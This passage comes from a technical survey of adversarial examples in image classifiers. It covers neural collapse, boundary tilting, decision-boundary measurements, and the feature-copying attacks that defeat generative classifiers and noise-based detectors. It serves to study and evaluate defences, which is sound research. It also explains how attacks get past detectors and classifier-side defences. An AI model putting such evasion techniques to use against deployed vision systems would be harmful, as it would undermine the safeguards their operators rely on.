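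Several defences build in the arrangement from the start. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) gives an algorithm that constructs the class centres one at a time, and approximates robustness in feature space as half the smallest distance between centres. This approximation assumes that the features of each class form a single Gaussian cloud. *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2026) fixes the class centres at the corners of a simplex, six units apart, and trains the feature extractor to cluster each class's features around its centre. Neither construction limits the gain, so neither implies a larger input margin.

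### Directions that the classifier ignores

*Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Zou, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes a different weakness in the final layer. A network usually has more features than classes, so some directions in feature space are perpendicular to every row of W. Features can move any distance along these directions without changing any logit. With l features and m classes, the directions span a space of at least l − m dimensions, which is at least 1,048 for an ImageNet network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. The directions depend only on W, so they are the same for every image.

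Every class region therefore stretches to infinity, and features arbitrarily far from those of a real example can receive exactly the same probabilities. Zou and colleagues suspect that this makes adversarial examples universal. They conjecture that, for most networks and any two images from different classes, an imperceptible change to the first image can move its features onto a line that runs from the second image's features along one of the ignored directions. The altered image would then receive the second image's probabilities.

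The theorem about ignored directions is sound, at least for features that can take any real value, but the conjecture has no proof. Moving along an ignored direction cannot change the prediction, so these directions are not adversarial in the usual sense. To change the class, the features must cross a boundary, which requires movement at right angles to every ignored direction. The ignored directions only enlarge the set of feature vectors that would give the attacker the wrong class, and whether a small change in pixels can reach that set depends on J. Any linear layer with more features than classes has ignored directions, including the final layer of an adversarially trained network, so they cannot explain why one network is more vulnerable than another. The argument gives some support for rejection, because moving far enough along an ignored direction takes the features away from every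 centroid.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe another connection between vulnerability and the nearest-centroid rule. They study linear classifiers that separate two classes directly from pixels. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector points from the mean image of one class to the mean image of the other. They call the angle between this vector and any other linear classifier's weight vector the deviation angle, δ.

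Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two mean images, which lie a distance D apart. Each mean is then (D/2) cos δ from the boundary. This distance is largest for the nearest-centroid classifier, where δ is zero, and shrinks towards zero as δ approaches a right angle. Tanay and Griffin define the strength of adversarial examples by reflecting a class mean through the boundary and comparing the reflected point's distance to the other class mean with its distance to the original mean. This strength equals δ when the boundary passes through the midpoint. If the boundary is closer to one mean, the strength differs between the classes, and δ alone no longer describes it.

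A classifier can have a large deviation angle and still be accurate. If the images hardly vary in some direction, adding a large weight in that direction tilts the boundary but barely changes the scores of real images. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points. An attacker isn't limited to images that resemble the data, and can cross the boundary with a very small change in the low-variance direction.

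Tanay and Griffin produced the effect with images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a wide margin, learned to classify the images by their right halves. Fooling it required turning black into white, so by their definition it had no adversarial examples, despite being linear and having 10,000 inputs. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, which penalises large weights, the deviation angle stayed at about 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier tilted to 87 degrees to fit every noisy training image, and barely visible changes could fool it.

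They found the same pattern when they trained support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. As they weakened the regularisation, the deviation angle rose from about 4 degrees to 83, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle. Some tilt away from the nearest-centroid classifier therefore improves accuracy, but tilting beyond that point only fits chance patterns in the training data.

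These experiments count against a simple reading of the linear account, in which high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin also point out that, as an image gains pixels, the score can grow as fast as the change an attacker can make to it. When they enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbation needed per pixel hardly changed. Their analysis covers linear classifiers. They hypothesize that tilting also makes deep networks vulnerable, partly because the perturbations look similarly noisy, but they did not show this.

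Their result is also not a reason to use a nearest-centroid rule in the final layer of a deep network. The relevant angle is between Jᵀ(w_i − w_j) and the difference between mean images in pixel space, and a tidy arrangement of features does not control it. In their last experiment, they whitened the digits before training the classifier on 3s and 7s. Whitening is a linear step that stretches the data until every direction has the same variance. Here it acts as a simple feature extractor with an enormous gain in the directions where the digits barely vary. They regularised the classifier in the whitened space, with the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Its test error was 1.5%, but in pixel space its weight vector was almost at a right angle to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, and changes with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to make it misclassify digits. Rounding errors in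 directions that should have had no variance made this case extreme, but a milder step that normalised each pixel separately still produced an angle of about 86 degrees, with a test error of 1.2%.

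## Measurements of features and decision boundaries in trained networks

An input margin can be small because the feature margin is small or because the gain is large. Theory alone is not enough to determine which is true of a real network, so researchers have measured trained networks. Some track how features move under attack, and others look for decision boundaries directly in pixel space. The feature measurements test classifier-side defences more directly, because ordinary training, if it runs long enough, already produces the feature arrangement that many of those defences try to impose.

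### Neural collapse

Large networks usually reach a stage at which they classify every training image correctly, while the loss keeps falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called everything after this point the terminal phase of training. They found that the features and the final layer become steadily more regular during it, and named the process neural collapse. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, describes its four parts. For features z, class means μ_c and an overall mean μ_G, they are:

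1. The features of each training image move to the mean of its class, z → μ_c.
2. The class means form a simplex arrangement around μ_G.
3. Each row w_c of the final layer's weights comes to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G.
4. The network assigns each feature vector to the nearest class mean.

The usual measure of the first part is the trace of Σ_B†Σ_W, where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The trace falls to zero as each class's features shrink to a point. Unlike a raw feature margin, it stays the same when every feature is multiplied by the same factor.

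The fourth part goes beyond the algebraic link between softmax and nearest-centroid classifiers because the centroids are now the means of real features. The features of every training image coincide with their class centroid, which is as far from the nearest decision boundary as class means of that length allow. If feature margins determined robustness, these networks should be hard to fool.

In early work on neural collapse, Papyan and colleagues reported that networks became more robust during the terminal phase of training, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) still lists this among the phase's benefits. Kothapalli's review also counts adversarial robustness among the advantages of separating classes widely and packing each one tightly. However, a network can become more robust during training and still not be very robust at the end. The usual theory of neural collapse cannot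 settle whether collapsed networks are robust. It shows that a simplex minimises the loss when the features are treated as free variables, but it leaves out the layers that compute the features, so it cannot show how much those layers amplify a small change in the pixels.

Collapse occurs mostly on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18's features for CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse. In several settings, networks with more collapse on the training set performed worse on new data.

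### Attacks on collapsed networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked networks that had collapsed almost completely. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, with three runs each. They then perturbed the training images with ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and, as a control, with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.

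The noise hardly changed the simplex. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and when the researchers grouped the attacked features by their true class, they found neither tight clusters nor a simplex. Both reappeared when they grouped the same features by the class the network predicted. The mean of each predicted group pointed within about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, of the mean of the ordinary images in that class. For comparison, the means of ten classes in a simplex are 96 degrees apart. Su and colleagues call this movement from one class's cluster to another's "cluster leaping". It occurs even though the attack is designed only to raise the loss on the correct class and, unlike attacks that copy another image's features, has no target in feature space.

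The small angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging can produce it. Images with the same wrong label come from several original classes, and in a simplex the means of all the other classes average to a vector pointing directly away from the wrong class's mean. Suppose an attack moved every feature vector only halfway towards the wrong class's mean, and all the other classes contributed equally. Each vector would have only just reached the boundary, but the group's average would still point exactly at the wrong class's mean.

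A second experiment avoids this problem. Su and colleagues altered the images in each class to be classified as the next class in the list, so all the images with a given wrong label came from a single class. If the attack had moved the features only halfway to the target class, they would have been 48 degrees from the target mean. Instead, the class means after the attack again formed a nearly equal-angled arrangement that lined up with the original one. The means varied in length and the individual features were more scattered than before the attack, but the attack had clearly moved the features well past the boundary.

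With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, about the same as the noise. The noise barely moves the features, while the adversarial perturbation moves them from one class mean to another. How much the network amplifies a perturbation therefore depends heavily on its direction, and in the worst directions the amplification is large enough to cancel the best feature margins that an arrangement of this size can offer. Such a network already has the simplex arrangement, so a classifier-side defence that only reproduces it adds nothing new.

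### Robust networks with and without collapse

Adversarial training also leads to a simplex arrangement. Su and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples until they classified all the training images correctly, attacked or not. The ordinary and attacked features both collapsed, and the angle between each class's ordinary and attacked means shrank towards zero, so the two sets of images shared one simplex. The attacked features were more spread out around the means. A nearest-centroid rule on these features also withstood the attacks.

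An ordinary and an adversarially trained network can thus have nearly identical geometry on unaltered training images, although the attack fools the ordinary network on all of these images and the adversarially trained one on none. The networks differ in how far the attack moves their features. On attacked test images, however, the adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy below 40%, and their features no longer formed a simplex.

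Neural collapse is not sufficient for robustness, and results with TRADES, a robust training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, show that it is not necessary either. The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the unaltered and attacked images. The divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Su and colleagues multiplied it by 6 and trained networks until both terms were nearly zero on the training set. The networks were robust, but their features did not approach a simplex, and the measures of collapse stayed about ten times as far from zero as under adversarial training. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and under L2 attacks.

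### Early layers

The attack's effect builds up as the image passes through the network. Su and colleagues measured the features after each block of an ordinarily trained network and found that attacked and unaltered images were about equally clustered in the early layers but differed in later ones. They also built a nearest-centroid classifier from the class means at each layer. On images that fooled the complete network every time, the early-layer classifiers were still right about 40% of the time, for both training and test images.

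This result does not show that early layers are a defence. The attacks targeted the whole network's loss, and adversarial examples made for one model often fail on another, such as the early-layer classifier. An adaptive attack on that classifier might reduce its accuracy much further. The result does fit the Lipschitz bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, where most of the possible amplification came from multiplying the bounds of many layers.

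### Feature stability and robust accuracy

If an attack succeeds by moving features, the distance they move might serve as a measure of robustness. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared this distance with accuracy in 48 small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three one-step attacks, at five budgets. All three attacks follow the gradient g of the loss, but they scale it differently:

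- The sign attack, which is the fast gradient sign method, adds ε sign(g).
- The L2 attack adds εg/‖g‖₂.
- The third attack adds εg/‖g‖∞, so only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε.

Ismalej and colleagues mapped the last hidden layer's features into three dimensions. They divided the average distance between each image's positions before and after the attack by the median distance between unattacked images. They also checked how often an image's original position was among the ten nearest to its position after the attack.

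The defences ranked in opposite orders on robust accuracy and feature stability. When each network was tested on the attack it had trained with, the networks trained on the third attack lost the least accuracy, but their features were the least stable at the three larger budgets. At the second-largest budget, an image's original position was among the ten nearest only 55% of the time.

Much of the conflict comes from the test. At that budget, the average Euclidean size of the perturbation was 1.33 for the sign attack, 0.76 for the L2 attack and 0.32 for the third attack. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost.

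| Training | Sign attack | L2 attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| Sign attack | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| L2 attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| Third attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

Against their own attacks, the three adversarially trained networks lose 18.6, 22.0 and 8.9 points, which ranks the third defence first. Within any single column, it ranks last of the three, as it does on the feature measures. The apparent reversal therefore mainly shows why defences should not be compared on attacks of unequal strength.

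Feature movement and accuracy still give somewhat different results when measured under the same attack. Under the sign attack at the largest budget, training on the third attack reduced feature movement about 55% as much as training on the sign attack did, but improved accuracy only about 25% as much. The two measures can differ because accuracy depends on whether the features cross a decision boundary, which isn't determined by distance alone. These results come from small, fully connected networks and one-step attacks, so the percentages may not hold for larger image classifiers.

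### Boundaries in pixel space

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured input margins in many directions. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70 on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that altered the prediction. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the previous ones. They also drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by these changes and searched along each one for the decision boundary.

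The optimiser found all 50 directions for every image. The table gives the accuracy when an attacker may move the image a given Euclidean distance along only the first or only the tenth direction. Without an attack, the ordinary network's accuracy is 95.25% and the adversarially trained network's is 90.83%.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
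|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43 | 83.82 | 86.29 | 90.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 | 79.93 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.40 | 87.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.33 | 73.57 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.72 | 17.26 |

A change of length 0.5, the standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10, along any one of the first ten directions is enough to fool the ordinary network on every image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between the chosen ones. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on thin spikes of a wrong class. However, the distances measured in these in-between directions are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers left out boundary points that would require impossible pixel values, and distant points are more likely to require them. For the ordinary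 network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions remained.

Linearity alone also cannot explain all fifty directions. With ten classes, nine logit gaps separate the correct class from the others, and in a linear network each gap changes only along its own gradient. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the search would use up those nine gradients after nine directions, and no further change orthogonal to them could alter the prediction. The network must therefore be noticeably nonlinear over the distances involved, even if it looks almost linear along a straight line towards the nearest boundary.

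Paiton and colleagues measured this bending on 50 of the images, using networks with smooth activation functions. At each boundary point they calculated the principal curvatures, which describe how sharply the boundary bends in each direction along its surface. The boundary bent more in the directions found by the attack than in random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. It had a much larger effect than the choice between the two architectures, although the adversarially trained WideResNet had larger margins than the adversarially trained ResNet. Adversarial training also increased the distance from the images to the boundary on MNIST.

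### Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some theorists argue that no choice of classifier or training can remove adversarial examples, because these examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The argument relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many such spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that takes up at least half of the volume. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to two classes on concentric spheres. If a classifier gets even a small fixed share of the points on a high-dimensional sphere wrong, most of the other points lie close to an error.

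Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered data. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the theorem in a corrected form. Images are points in the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and the images of class i have a probability density that never exceeds U_i. The classifier assigns less than half of the cube to class i. A random image of that class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a different prediction, with probability at least

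1 − U_i exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, U_i would be 1, and for ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. Two random points in the cube of CIFAR-sized images are typically 22.6 apart, so a change of length 1 is small. The argument is sound and applies to any classifier, including softmax and nearest-centroid classifiers.

Real images are not spread evenly. If a class occupies only a fraction v of the cube, its density must reach at least 1/v somewhere, so a small v makes U_i very large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated v by drawing the tightest box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For a set of vegetable-seed photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class box had volume about exp(−0.80n), with n = 3,072. The theorem then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, more than the typical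 distance between two random points. At 96 × 96 pixels the exponent was −2.91n, so the theorem becomes less informative as resolution rises.

These volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class to calculate them. But they are so small that moderate errors would not change the conclusion about the bound. Earlier work by Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if a class is concentrated in a tiny volume, but that this is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. It is therefore still an open theoretical question whether robust classifiers of natural images are possible.

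### The effect of image resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether more pixels make networks easier to fool in practice. They shrank the images in three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of inputs changed. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures at each resolution, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

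That change fell as resolution rose, with few exceptions. For the most robust network at each resolution, it was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 on a set of food photographs, and more than 20 times smaller on a set of AI-generated images where the task was to identify each image's generator. Making a network assign an image to a particular wrong class took a somewhat larger change, but the difference also shrank as resolution rose.

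In the food dataset, high-resolution networks were more vulnerable than low-resolution ones under a fixed limit on the change per pixel, but less vulnerable under a fixed limit on the perturbation's total Euclidean length. As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the typical change per pixel fell from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255. The Euclidean length still rose by a factor of about 2.6, because the larger images have 39 times as many inputs.

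The finding also differs from that of Tanay and Griffin, who enlarged digits for a linear classifier and saw almost no change in the perturbation needed per pixel. Enlarging a small image doesn't add the fine texture that a high-resolution photograph contains and a network can learn to use. The architectures may also handle some image sizes better than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the images or the networks.

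### How much of image space a class fills

A related explanation concerns the regions that networks assign to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images to which a network gives one class a probability above 0.9, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the class's probability until it passed 0.9.

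They estimated the dimension of each set in two ways. The participation ratio is (Σλ_j)²/Σλ_j², where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized images vary equally in all directions. The second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours and gives a lower bound here. For an ordinary WideResNet with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

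Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network accepts exponentially more images as cats than people do, and that every image is consequently close to the "cat" region. They illustrate the second step with a simple model in which the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point x to its surface is approximately

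(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is an average radius. Two random coordinates between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the remaining gap within the ellipsoid's own dimensions. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for thin ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

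The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Even in the model, then, high dimension alone would not put adversarial examples within the usual budget, so the shape and position of the real regions must matter as well.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the figure of 10 describes only the photographs in a dataset, not every image a person would recognise as a cat. A cat photograph with faint noise in every pixel still looks like a cat, so that larger set also extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The network's figure depends on the sampling method. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, so if each noise image needs only a small adjustment, the finished samples will also vary in nearly every direction.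 The participation ratio of 3,060 is therefore partly another sign that confident "cat" images lie close to almost any noise image.

The same pattern appears in a model without a fixed list of classes. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space and can classify an image by picking the class description with the highest cosine similarity. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images with a similarity above 0.6, whereas real photographs reach only about 0.3 for a simple description. At CLIP's normal input size of 150,528 values, the samples' participation ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. A string of meaningless letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets of samples looked like noise. Replacing a learned final layer with cosine similarity to text therefore doesn't remove the problem. This doesn't fully rule out the softmax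 as a cause, because CLIP's training applies a softmax to the similarities.

### What the correlation with robustness can show

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower measured dimension, and random noise was further from those regions. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250. A few classes in these networks had values near 100, and samples from those classes began to be recognisable as dogs, horses and deer. The trend was the same on ImageNet.

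The fixed threshold of 0.9 may account for some of the correlation. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60 to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects typical images for an ordinary network and unusually clear ones for a robust network. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant would change which images pass the threshold, and possibly the measured dimension, without changing any prediction or input margin.

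Even without this problem, a correlation would not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training could lower the gain, which could both enlarge the input margins and make the sampling process move further from its starting noise. Moving further would reduce the measured dimension. No experiment in this comparison changed the dimension while keeping everything else the same.

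Observations like these are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though the participation ratios of its class regions ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can be partly robust without low-dimensional regions. It is still unknown whether a network without such regions can match the most robust networks. The evidence against neural collapse as an explanation of robustness is stronger, because TRADES networks are robust without it and ordinary networks are fragile even though they show it. To find out whether the features or the classifier causes the fragility, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed.

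## Experiments that separate the features from the classifier

Researchers can test a network's feature extractor and final layer separately. They can attack the features while ignoring the final layer, freeze the feature extractor and fit a new final layer on top of it, or keep the training procedure and change only the images. The results show that most of the weakness is in the feature extractor, although the final layer can make the network less robust than its features allow.

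### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked features directly. They took a source image x and an unrelated guide image x_g, and searched near the source for an image x′ whose features matched the guide's:

minimise ‖f(x′) − f(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

Here f is the feature extractor. The search uses neither class labels nor the final layer. With δ = 10/255, the changes were hard to see, and the altered image showed no trace of the guide.

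The experiment used 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. CaffeNet never gave an altered image its original class, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's class. On five other networks, the share given the guide's class was 97 to 100%. Networks that the altered images were not made for often misclassified them too, but usually not as the guide's class.

In CaffeNet's last hidden layer, the altered image's features were, on average, only 12% as far from the guide's features as the source's were. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among real images. The attack can therefore imitate the features of one particular image, as well as move features near a wrong class's mean, as Su and colleagues observed.

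When Sabour and colleagues replaced the extractor with its linear approximation around the source image, the resulting perturbations left at least 80% of the feature distance. The Jacobian at the original image therefore can't account for how far the features move. They also attacked networks with random, untrained weights. The remaining distance was again 12% with orthonormal random weights, and 26% with ordinary random weights. These networks had not been trained with any loss, so features can be easy to copy without softmax or cross-entropy. However, distances between untrained features may have little to do with classes, which weakens the comparison.

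The attack sometimes failed on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, where the researchers had to allow changes so large that the guide image became visible.

### Why a new classifier cannot separate identical features

Tramèr and colleagues used feature copying to break the defence in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, that defence feeds features from a trained VGG network to a generative model, which scores how well each class accounts for them. It also rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. The generative model is complicated and partly random, and standard attacks did badly against it. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed it every time by altering each image, within 8/255, until its VGG features resembled those of an unaltered image from another class.

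A classifier that uses only the features f(x) has the form h(f(x)). Suppose x′ shows a cat, x_g shows a dog and f(x′) = f(x_g). Then h must assign both images the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. This is true whether h is a softmax classifier, a nearest-centroid rule or a generative model.

In practice the match is only approximate. If the features of x′ lie a distance r from those of x_g, a classifier can still tell the images apart, but only by placing a boundary within r of the guide's features. Since nearly any image can serve as a guide, the classifier would need boundaries very close to the features of nearly every image, which would make it fragile in a different way.

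Rejection is more promising, because a rule could refuse to classify features that differ slightly from those of real images. Sabour and colleagues checked copied features for such differences by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of real images near the guide. The copied features fitted it about as well as those of other real neighbours. Adversarial examples made in the usual way, by targeting a label, fitted much less well. A rejection rule could therefore catch ordinary attacks but miss feature copying.

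This happened to a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits respond abnormally. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) introduced the detector and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues then made attack images whose logits matched those of an image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the match over random noise, the detector caught none.

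The same-features argument applies only to classifiers that use the last hidden layer. In CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, 66% of the distance remained even when the attack targeted that layer, so a classifier that also used early layers would have more information to use. This suggests a possible defence but doesn't yet show that it would work, because an adaptive attacker could target both layers at once.

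The argument is also much weaker when the feature extractor is robust. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make an adversarially trained network's logits for one image match those for an image from another class. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) shows that searching for an image with the same robust features as a target approximately recovers the target. In such a network, images with the same features largely look the same.

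### Changing the training images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used this property to build new training sets in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use "feature" to mean any numerical pattern in an image, such as how furry it looks. In a two-class problem with y = ±1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes each image by δ, within the budget, to make y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. It is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative. They hypothesize that ordinary networks are fragile because they rely on non-robust features, which people can't see but which predict the class of new images.

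Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to build a "robust" version of CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until its features in the last hidden layer matched those of x. They gave the resulting image the label of x. Patterns that the robust network ignored should then come from the random starting image and be unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, and the resulting images looked more like their starting images than like x.

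They then trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with L2 budgets for the attacks.

| Training images | Training method | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Robust set | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
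| Robust set, started from noise | Ordinary | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Control set | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to about 48%, so ordinary training of a softmax classifier doesn't always produce a completely fragile network. But the robustness still depended on adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network had selected the patterns. Much of the robustness also disappeared at the larger budget.

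### Learning from mislabelled images

The second experiment in the same paper tested whether non-robust patterns are enough to classify real images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t, added a perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network classify the image as t, and labelled the result t. To a person, the new training set looked like the old one with wrong labels. A new network trained on it still classified unaltered, correctly labelled test images with accuracy far above the 10% expected from guessing.

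When the researchers chose the target classes at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. In a stricter experiment, they always used the next class as the target, so all images of one class received the label of the next. A network that learned from the visible content would then predict the next class and get almost every test image wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version.

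The new networks did not share a final layer with the network that produced the perturbations, so the perturbations can't merely exploit a quirk of that layer. This also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Among five architectures trained on the mislabelled set, those that learned more from it were also more easily fooled by the original network's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way instead.

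### Challenges to this reading

Critics replied in the journal Distill, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh showed that perturbations towards random targets can also shift robust patterns slightly towards the new label, so a network can learn something from those patterns. Engstrom and colleagues accept this for the random version, but point out that the robust patterns favour the wrong answer in the fixed version. The fixed version is therefore the better evidence, even though its accuracies are lower.

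Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. So some adversarial examples are errors of a particular network and do not depend on any predictive pattern. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant that adversarial examples come only from useful patterns or only from the dataset. But they argue that fixing such errors would not be enough, because a network could still rely on non-robust patterns.

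What a new network can learn from the perturbations also depends on the source network that made them, not only on the images. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) repeated the mislabelling experiment with source networks trained for different numbers of epochs. The new networks were less accurate when the source network had thicker boundaries, across which its confidence changes more gradually.

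In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels. They trained some networks to recognise altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), some to fill in hidden patches and some to remove noise, then fitted a linear classifier to the features. The table gives results on Tiny-ImageNet as a share of the same method's accuracy on natural images.

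| Training method | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Removing noise | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that the patterns fail to predict labels, because a model trained without labels would be unlikely to learn faint patterns that are mainly useful for predicting them. The training objective does seem important, since adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

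Their other objection concerns the robust set. An ordinarily trained network kept only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 14.35% under PGD. When they trained networks on robust sets with all four methods, the least robust method had 0.23% or 1.16% accuracy, depending on which network had produced the set. These results show that selecting better training images is a poor substitute for adversarial training. They don't contradict the earlier figures from Ilyas and colleagues, because most of those tests used a different norm.

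### An ordinary final layer on robust features

A more direct test is to keep the feature extractor fixed and replace only the final layer. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with an adversarially trained network that had 45.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They divided it into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on unaltered images. Retraining only the final layer and the normalisation step before it raised robustness slightly, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

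They then fitted new linear layers for new tasks, again using only unaltered images. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered and attacked images. The attack budget is 8/255, or 5/255 where the features come from ImageNet.

| Features trained on | New task | Ordinary features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 |
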